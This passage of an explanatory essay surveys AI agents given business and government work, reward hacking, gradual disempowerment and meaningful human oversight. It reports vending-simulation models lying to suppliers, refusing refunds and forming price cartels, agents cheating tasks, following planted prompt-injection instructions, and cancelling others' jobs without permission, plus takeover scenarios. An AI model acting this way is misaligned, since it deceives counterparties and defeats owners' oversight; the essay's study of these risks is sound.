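Trade between colleagues went better. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling*, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each in December 2025 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then wrote listings, negotiated and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without supervision. The average deal was about $22, so a bad one did little harm, and the employees had already said what they wanted and at what prices.

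### The simulated vending machine

Office shops are too few and too unusual to compare models with, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices, and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so the simulation tests both business sense and whether a model can keep to a plan.

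Andon Labs published the newest results in September 2026, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. It also runs an "arena" in which several models operate competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
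| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the rates of a distributor who had just retired. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes, as a standing policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers who had sent goods twice by mistake. Deals between the models were also unreliable.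 In an arena run earlier in the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

General ability is a poor guide to these scores. Claude Fable 5.1 beat the expert standard in TasteVal on the central estimate, but averaged only $5,422 running a vending machine. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so a company might well choose Sol even though it lies, while Astra is honest and earns 8% more.

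Claudius failed by giving things away, which Anthropic blames on training that rewards helpfulness. Several of the simulated shopkeepers failed by cheating people, probably in part because they were told that only the final bank balance counts. These instructions don't fully explain the cheating, since GPT-6 Astra had the same ones and made the most money without lying. Still, an owner who hands a business to an agent would be unwise to name profit as the only goal and trust the agent to be honest and give refunds anyway.

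### Text-based office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a much wider range of work. The MIT FutureTech research team turned 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations into about 12,000 concrete examples. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

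| Quality, without edits | Success rate, all models tested | Projected rate for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better (7+) | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| Average worker or better (8+) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27.0% | 78–91% |

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The fitted curve for minimally sufficient work is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀T)),

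where T is the time in minutes that a person needs. It gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour one. In METR's tests, where the time horizons discussed earlier come from, success falls off about four times as steeply. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is the kind of work, since METR used mostly software problems with one right answer. If they are right, office workers will probably see AI get steadily better at everything they write, with no sudden jump from short tasks to long ones. The best models went from 60% to over 70% on tasks of an hour and a half between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2025.

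The projection for 2030 extends that trend, and Mertens and colleagues call it a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The tasks also suited the models. GPT-4 had selected them as tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, each prompt contained all the information needed, and none required opening a file or contacting a colleague.

Running an office takes more than individual answers that score 7. Paying a supplier might involve five steps: reading the invoice, matching it to an order, checking that the goods arrived, choosing the right account and approving the payment. If each step succeeds 88% of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed 53% of the time. At 97% per step, the figure is 86%. Even an office that did only single-step tasks at 97% would produce 300 unlabelled, unusable results in every 10,000. Somebody would have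 to read everything to find them, which would take up much of the time that the AI saved.

Some of the office's work was also already done when the models received their prompts. In a real office, somebody has to notice that an invoice is missing, find out which of two contracts is current, and decide whether the complaint or the audit comes first. Requiring high reliability also narrows the range of suitable work. None of the models in the study, which covers models up to autumn 2025, reached an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person longer than about five minutes.

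AI agents do worse on tests of whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours each on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At the launch, the best agent passed on six projects (2.5%). AI has improved a great deal since then, so that score is a starting point and only weak evidence of what current models can do.

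*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer test, in which six of the best models available attempted actual work from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for its employees. This result is compatible with the high success rates that Mertens and colleagues found, because Epoch's work is mostly research and writing, and its standard is presumably stricter than a 7.

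### What governments have delegated

Two governments have announced a larger role for AI than any company gave it in these experiments. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. Rama promised it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption.

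Although Diella has the title of minister, the presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting it up and for its functioning. Parliament can question ministers and vote them out of office, and in this case the person who answers to it is the prime minister. Rama announced that tenders would be transferred to Diella in steps, which differ a good deal. Checking whether bids are complete is routine, while picking the winner allocates public money. If Diella came to pick winners, the criteria in its instructions and the officials who write them would matter more than the choice of minister.

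In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National AI System" would become a non-voting advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies, from January 2026. Its role is to analyse proposals and give technical advice. Ministers still make the decisions and answer for the results, but a system that advises at every meeting could have more influence than an official who signs off a single file.

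The country's plans for AI agents in public services go further, because an agent can act on an application as well as comment on it. An agent that renews a driving licence when the form is complete follows a rule that people wrote, and a mistake is easy to correct. Refusing someone a benefit takes judgement and can do serious harm, as earlier failures of automated benefit systems have shown. A target for the share of services that agents handle would therefore be a poor measure of human control, because it leaves out which decisions agents make and whether an official still signs every refusal.

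### How often agents cheat

An agent can also cheat on a task by finding a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might change the tests, and one that has to check 50 contracts might read ten and report that all 50 are in order. This is worse for an office than an ordinary mistake because the result looks like success.

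Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of such behaviour on 1 December. It also works for AI developers, but it pays for these tests itself and publishes the results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. The table applies these rates to 10,000 comparable tasks and to a batch of 100, on the assumption that each task has the same independent risk.

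| Model | Cheating rate | Expected cases in 10,000 tasks | Chance of at least one case in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 410 | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5,090 | almost certain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 | almost certain |

At the lower rate, auditors who checked 100 of the 10,000 tasks at random would find no cheating 45% of the time (0.992¹⁰⁰), even if they recognised every case they examined.

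The assumption of equal risk is doubtful, though. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%. An office whose work resembled that scenario would have 2,000 cases in 10,000, and most other offices would have none. A company therefore needs the rate for its own kind of work rather than an average over 25 scenarios.

The opportunity to cheat also matters. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for reward hacking in TasteVal and found none in the final submissions of the leading models, including Opus 5.5. They believe this is partly because they designed the prompts and tasks to discourage it. Luck may also have helped, since a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs has about a one-in-six chance of completing 42 runs without cheating. The auditor that searched for cheating was also an agent based on Opus 5.5, and people reviewed only the cases it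 flagged. If Opus 5.5 tends to miss its own cheating, the true number could be higher.

An outsider can also turn an honest agent against its owner. Office agents read emails, invoices and web pages from strangers, which can contain hidden instructions, such as to change the bank account for a payment. In Gray Swan's tests of this attack, which gave the attacker up to 15 attempts, the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed the planted instructions 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, followed them 94.3% of the time. An agent that pays invoices receives far more than 15 messages, and a fraudster can keep sending malicious ones at almost no cost.

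## Why people might hand over control step by step

An agent that cheats on 4% of its tasks may still cost so little that a company keeps it and cuts back on checking. Several researchers argue that many decisions like this, each sensible to the people who make it, could together leave humanity with little influence over the economy and government. The outcome takes its name from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and it does not require any AI to rebel. The argument has five premises:

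1. AI comes to run a company or an office better and more cheaply than people can.
2. Organisations that remove people from their decisions outcompete those that keep them.
3. Each organisation saves money by cutting oversight, while others bear part of the harm.
4. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
5. Nobody coordinates a halt.

It follows that human influence shrinks with each handover, until people can no longer change where the system is going. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The premises are probably not independent, since fierce competition makes both cutting oversight and refusing to stop more likely, so the combined chance would be higher. The premises can also be partly true, in which case people would lose only some of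 their influence.

### Why organisations delegate, and how fast

Organisations delegated decisions long before AI existed. In an essay for the magazine *Persuasion*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama compares AI agents to subordinates in a hierarchy. Managers have to delegate because their subordinates often know more and can react faster, which is why the best armies give junior officers a lot of freedom. But giving subordinates more freedom reduces managers' control. Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, went bankrupt in 1995 after giving too much authority to a young trader, Nick Leeson.

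Managers control people by setting rules beforehand, reviewing their work afterwards, and choosing whom to appoint. Fukuyama thinks the most effective of these is appointing someone whose judgement and loyalty the manager trusts. Rules and reviews can also restrain AI agents, but he expects people to have much less control over an AI's judgement. He still expects them to be tempted to give it more authority because of its speed and knowledge.

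Most financial institutions tightened their controls after Barings collapsed, which shows that organisations can learn from handing over too much authority. They had the chance to learn because the mistake ruined only one bank. But if thousands of companies use the same few AI models, a single fault could appear in all of them at once, and Fukuyama warns that some split-second decisions will be very hard to reverse.

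Other critics doubt that organisations will change so quickly. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends a view that he and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as normal technology". They compare AI to the industrial revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. They divide its spread into four stages: better models, products built on those models, early adoption, and a reorganisation of work that takes decades. Electricity spread in a similar way. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove the machines through gears and belts, and replacing it with an electric generator brought little benefit. The benefits came when owners rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained people, which took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the last stage, the reorganisation of work, has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

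Slow adoption would give managers, unions and voters time to choose which decisions to keep. It is weaker evidence that no handover will happen by 2050, because Narayanan expects organisations to have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now". The argument for a gradual handover also assumes many small steps, so it still holds if those steps are slow.

AI could also spread faster than electricity did, because it can help redesign the work. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. This shows how quickly one company changed the way its code is written, but it doesn't show who decides what the code is for. Narayanan makes an exception for AI that improves itself, which could make the future unlike the past.

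### The production web

A company may want to keep its managers but be unable to afford them if its rivals operate without any. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story about where this pressure could lead. Software companies sell an assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms where people still make the decisions fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else.

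People benefit for a while, as workers leave with generous pay-offs and goods become very cheap. But the firms' AI systems have learned objectives that nobody can read, and even board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive.

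Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one member wanders off for a moment. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, so Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each AI better goals.

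In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch also forecasts a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of the risk in the 2030s. This is a personal estimate, and the story shows only that the outcome is conceivable.

The speed of this process depends on how large an advantage automation brings. Suppose automated firms start with 5% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while firms run by people grow by 2%. The ratio of automated firms' sales to the other firms' sales then rises by a factor of 1.10/1.02 each year. Automated firms have about a quarter of the market after 24 years and half after 39. With an advantage of that size, competition alone would still leave firms run by people with most of the market in 2050. But firms can also copy each other, as they do in Critch's story, which could spread automation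 much faster.

Removing people also may not give a firm any advantage. In the inventory experiment described earlier, the AI system did better when people made the final decision on each order. A firm with good reviewers could therefore beat a firm with none, at least for now. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change as AI work becomes too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely.

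A more serious problem for Critch's story is that a fully automated firm can compete as hard as any other and still pay its profits to shareholders, who can spend them on things people want. Competition explains why the managers leave, but not why the firm would turn against its owners. To explain that, the story has to assume that nobody can read or correct the AI's objectives, which is an assumption about AI safety rather than about markets.

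But owners can lose power in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Even if shareholders did keep control, this would not help people who own no shares.

### An experiment with competing agents

In Critch's story, each firm looks after its own business, and together they produce a result that nobody chose. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether something similar happens on a small scale. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings where several people need the same limited resource. In some runs, one AI agent acted for everybody. In others, each person had a separate agent, which could usually message the others. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study.

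| Setting | Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight AI budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% of the best possible value | 30% |
| Software release | Test machines needed before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled properly | 70.5% |
| Group orders and bookings | A food order or holiday lodging | Met one person's special request about twice as often | About half as often |

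The separate agents failed for different reasons. In the computing setting, many did nothing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a manager who looked only at the total score would reward it.

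At the clinic, agents had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, and then rebook the patient they had moved. Opus 5's agents often offered the urgent patient a later day instead. They did better when they could not send messages. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message about somebody's request.

Fairly simple rules fixed much of the problem. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to put off urgent patients and to act on information from relatives, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3%, well above that of the single agent. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed cases with a program that blocked the purchase until the agent had read all its messages. This fixed 73% of the cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

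The experiment supports the claim that agents can each work for their own user and still produce a bad result for the group. It also suggests that people tired of failed bookings might hand control to one AI that decides for everyone. A clinic can avoid the bad result by giving its agents better rules, but rival companies in an open market may have nobody who can set rules for all of them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that such remedies will not always be available. They used short tasks and did not test human teams, so the results do not show whether people would lose influence over years.

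### Who pays for checking

A company can give an AI more work without giving up control if somebody still checks what it does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this checking, or verification, will become the scarce resource in an economy full of AI agents. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The paper uses these two costs to divide work into four zones.

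| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results that a person could check in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, more work will move into the Runaway Risk Zone, where using unchecked AI is profitable for a company but dangerous for everyone else.

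A simple calculation shows how the incentives can diverge. Let v be the cost of checking a decision, p the chance that it causes harm, H the size of the harm, and s the share of the harm that the company pays for. If a check always catches the problem, then

checking pays for the company when v < s × p × H, and for society when v < p × H.

Suppose a check costs $20, one unchecked decision in a hundred causes $5,000 of harm, and the company pays for 30% of that harm. Skipping the check then saves the company $5 on average, because its share of the expected harm is only $15, but it costs everyone else $35.

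Liability law is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. If the company had to pay for all the harm, s would be 1 and checking would be worth the money. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. One with assets of $10 million would lose the same $10 million in a $2 billion accident as in a $20 million one. Harm that arises from the dealings of many companies is also hard to blame on a single one. In Critch's story, people cannot make a legal case against the firms, because competition policy is based on harm to consumers and the goods keep getting cheaper.

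The same calculation shows that dropping checks is sometimes right. If the AI improves until only three decisions in a thousand cause harm, the average harm per decision falls to $15, and a $20 check wastes money even for society as a whole. But the calculation leaves out a less direct benefit of checking. The people who do it learn how the business works and may notice when its goals have changed.

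Verification can also become easier. Computers can check proofs and programs, though they help less with hiring decisions or budgets. One AI can review another's work, but Catalini and colleagues argue that this creates false confidence because AI reviewers share blind spots with the systems they review. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and the AI that managed it had such shared blind spots.

The number of people able to check the AI's work may also shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work trains fewer people who could later judge the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also expect senior staff to help replace themselves by writing down what they know to train AI systems. These are predictions from an economic model, and companies could respond by training people with simulations, which the paper recommends.

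### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues explain why nobody should rely on organisations that run with hardly any people to serve people well. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions have always needed people to function. A government needs workers who pay taxes, officials who apply its rules and soldiers who obey orders, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and to avoid making them too angry. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order.

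Governments that live on oil revenue need their people less. They have little need to tax their citizens, and they can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could end up in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would have less to fear from protests.

Norway does not fit this pattern, since it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Nor do pensioners, whom many countries treat generously although they no longer work. Both examples suggest that institutions can outlast the needs that shaped them. But Norway still depends on its people's work and taxes, and pensioners can count on support from workers who expect to retire one day. No country has yet experienced what happens when the state hardly needs anyone.

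Customers would keep some power as long as they had money to spend. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put consumer spending at about 70% of the American economy and pay for labour at about 60%. Most people can buy things because they work, so lower wages would also reduce their power as customers.

People could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose people direct 95% of all spending today and AI systems direct the other 5%, for example on new data centres. If the spending directed by people grows by 2% a year and the spending directed by AI grows by 15%, then after 24 years people will spend 61% more than they do now but direct only 52% of the total. The economy will have grown by about 4.6% a year, so the official statistics will look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI operations outbid people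 for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford basic goods.

A government could tax the profits from AI and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income at a time when the state no longer needed their taxes. They make a similar point about other checks and balances. Governments can restrain companies, but companies can also use their wealth to influence governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

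Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. Societies argue, organise and sometimes change direction. Expectations can also change what happens, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect to lose influence to AI may resist before they lose it.

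Some resistance has already begun. In a survey earlier this year, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). But a data centre is easy to see, whereas few people would notice if a supermarket let software choose its suppliers. Resistance is also most likely to succeed while companies and governments still need the people resisting, so Jedlička's objection is stronger against the early stages of the argument than the late ones.

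### Whether anyone could call a halt

Millions of organisations decide separately what to delegate to AI, and nobody could get them all to agree. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and some of their leaders have asked for a slower pace. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown this year, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. OpenAI had temporarily slowed the growth of its models after its own security incidents, and had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

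OpenAI's pause shows that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. But the pause was temporary and covered only part of one company's work. Even if development slowed, companies could still delegate more to the models they already have.

No person or government controls the world economy today, but most economic decisions still involve somebody who can refuse, resign, complain or change their mind. People could lose this scattered influence, which answers another objection to the whole argument, that they have no control to hand over. The loss would be hard to see because no single decision would mark it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

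AI developers' expectations could also matter. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the belief that people will give up authority to AI the "silent consensus". He told the news site Axios that it is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, including some who dislike it (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). If developers think a handover is unavoidable, fewer of them will look for alternatives, which could make a handover more likely.

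### The dispute over "handoverism"

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about handing control to AI. Critics call the idea of deliberately letting AI take charge "handoverism". Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. People who hold this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that humans should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

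Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But Mills noted that Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

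Amodei responded the same day. In the full text, which NDTV Profit published, he calls it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He argues that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He distinguishes governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks can save lives but may need limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors. He adds that his rivals sell similar products and repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different. Axios told *Newsweek* that it stood by its report.

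The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing fits the kinds of control described at the beginning. Doing tasks covers carrying out actions and making routine decisions, while governing covers choosing goals. Allocating resources, as in the economy in Amodei's 2024 essay, falls somewhere between the two. The distinction doesn't fully answer the argument for gradual disempowerment, because that argument is about people losing their influence over goals as a result of handing over only tasks.

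Amodei's rivals take much the same position. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". According to The Straits Times, Altman also said that losing all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises two researchers who also reject a handover. Jan Leike disavows the "silent consensus". Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping well-behaved systems far enough ahead of dangerous ones to contain them. Barak thinks people will lose control on the current path.

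Mowshowitz confirms that Amodei's denial matches his earlier public statements, but argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover. He says the companies hope better training and monitoring will be enough, and that they talk about democracy without explaining how people would keep control of systems much cleverer than themselves. Barak's proposal would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set one.

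Some people inside the companies admit to a similar gap. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. Even if it were solved, people could still hand over their decisions to well-behaved machines. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one. That would require an agreement between rival companies and governments, which they have not reached.

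## What makes human oversight meaningful

Some AI leaders want people to stay in control, but a person can have the formal power to approve or stop a decision without having any real influence over it. Oversight is meaningful when overseers understand enough about the system, and have the time, authority and means, to change what it does. This definition leaves open how much understanding is enough and whether one person must have all of it. An early attempt to define the idea precisely came from the debate about autonomous weapons.

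### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but they had no detailed account of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test concerns what would happen if things were different, and it draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In simplified form, where R is a relevant human reason for doing X:

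if R held, the system would do X, and if R did not hold, the system would not do X.

A system can have a good record and still fail this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies in photos by detecting snow in the background, and would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A purchasing agent that always picks the cheapest supplier may please its owner for years because the cheapest supplier happens to be respectable. But if the agent would buy from a firm that used forced labour, and the owner would refuse to, the agent does not track the owner's reason for refusing.

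Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The condition fails if, for example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. It fails even though nobody has bad intentions. The same problem could arise between a software company and the office that buys its agent.

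These conditions allow machines a lot of autonomy. Nobody has to approve each action, and the system may track the reasons of a designer or legislator, not the operator. But someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, despite being in the loop. The conditions also do not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both. They do not settle whose reasons count, either. When software sets a delivery driver's route, the driver and the shareholders may want different things, and people have to choose between them on other grounds.

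### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person doing the job. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- **Causal power:** they can change the system or its effects enough to matter. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
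- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and not just to clear the queue.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, which gives them a short formula:

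Effectiveness = Moral responsibility + Fitting intentions.

A company therefore cannot make an employee responsible simply by naming them as the overseer. All four conditions come in degrees, and some measures help one while harming another. An overseer who must explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only refusals require a written report, approving everything becomes the easy choice. Job design also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work, and suggests that people who find the job motivating are more likely to have the right intentions.

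In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) spread the task of oversight across an organisation. They divide it into monitoring and intervening, and split what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access into three parts that can fail separately. A warning sign may be missing from the overseer's screen, present but unnoticed, or noticed but misread. To intervene, the overseer must be able and authorised to act, and a workable action must exist.

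Their framework also has three layers. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers look for falling accuracy across many patients and retrain the model. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces the rules the hospital must follow. No single person needs all the knowledge and power, but people have to pass information between layers, and each person may assume that someone else is checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system, they found this risk between its two official overseers.

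The frameworks define success differently. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, but an organisation can measure this only if harm is common enough to count. For rare disasters, it has to rely on conditions it can check beforehand, such as those in Sterz and colleagues' framework. Neither framework replaces tracking, because a well-informed and well-meaning overseer can still be supervising a system that does not respond to reasons people care about.

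### Three hard cases

The table applies the four conditions to three people or groups who are officially in charge.

| Overseer | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves every recommendation | Formally yes | Poor if there is no time to read the file | Weak after hours of routine | Doubtful if speed determines pay |
| Supervisor who can stop a system but not understand it | Yes, but only on or off | Poor | Yes | Yes |
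| Board that sets goals and sees only summaries | Over goals, and slowly | Second-hand | Yes | Usually |

The clerk's perfect approval rate does not prove that the oversight has failed, because a careful clerk would also approve everything if every recommendation were right. Meaningful oversight depends on whether the clerk would refuse a bad recommendation, which the employer can test by adding 50 known errors to the queue. The clerk's approval means something if the clerk catches 45 of them, but very little if the clerk catches five. Such tests should be rare, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. A clerk with no real choice may also stop feeling involved. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone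 crash than those who had one.

A stop button is useful only to a supervisor who knows when to press it and what will happen next. A chatbot can usually be stopped without harm, unlike a power grid. A supervisor who could not recognise any fault would be able to stop the system but not oversee it. Supervisors do not need to understand everything, however. PJM's dispatchers know enough to deal with an overloaded line, even though they cannot redo the software's calculation.

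The board has the most important kind of control, the choice of goals, but it may not learn how the system pursues them. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, an honest model earned the most, but a model that lied to suppliers came close, so a board that saw only the bank balances would have rated the two almost equally. Baum and colleagues call reasons like a board's, such as plans, values and commitments, "distal" because they are far removed from any single action. A board can check whether a system tracks these reasons only if it can see more than summaries, or has staff who do and who don't rely on the system or its managers for information.

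### Why people watch machines badly

Many overseers fail even when their employers give them information and authority. Bainbridge explained why in 1983, using chemical plants and aircraft cockpits as examples. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

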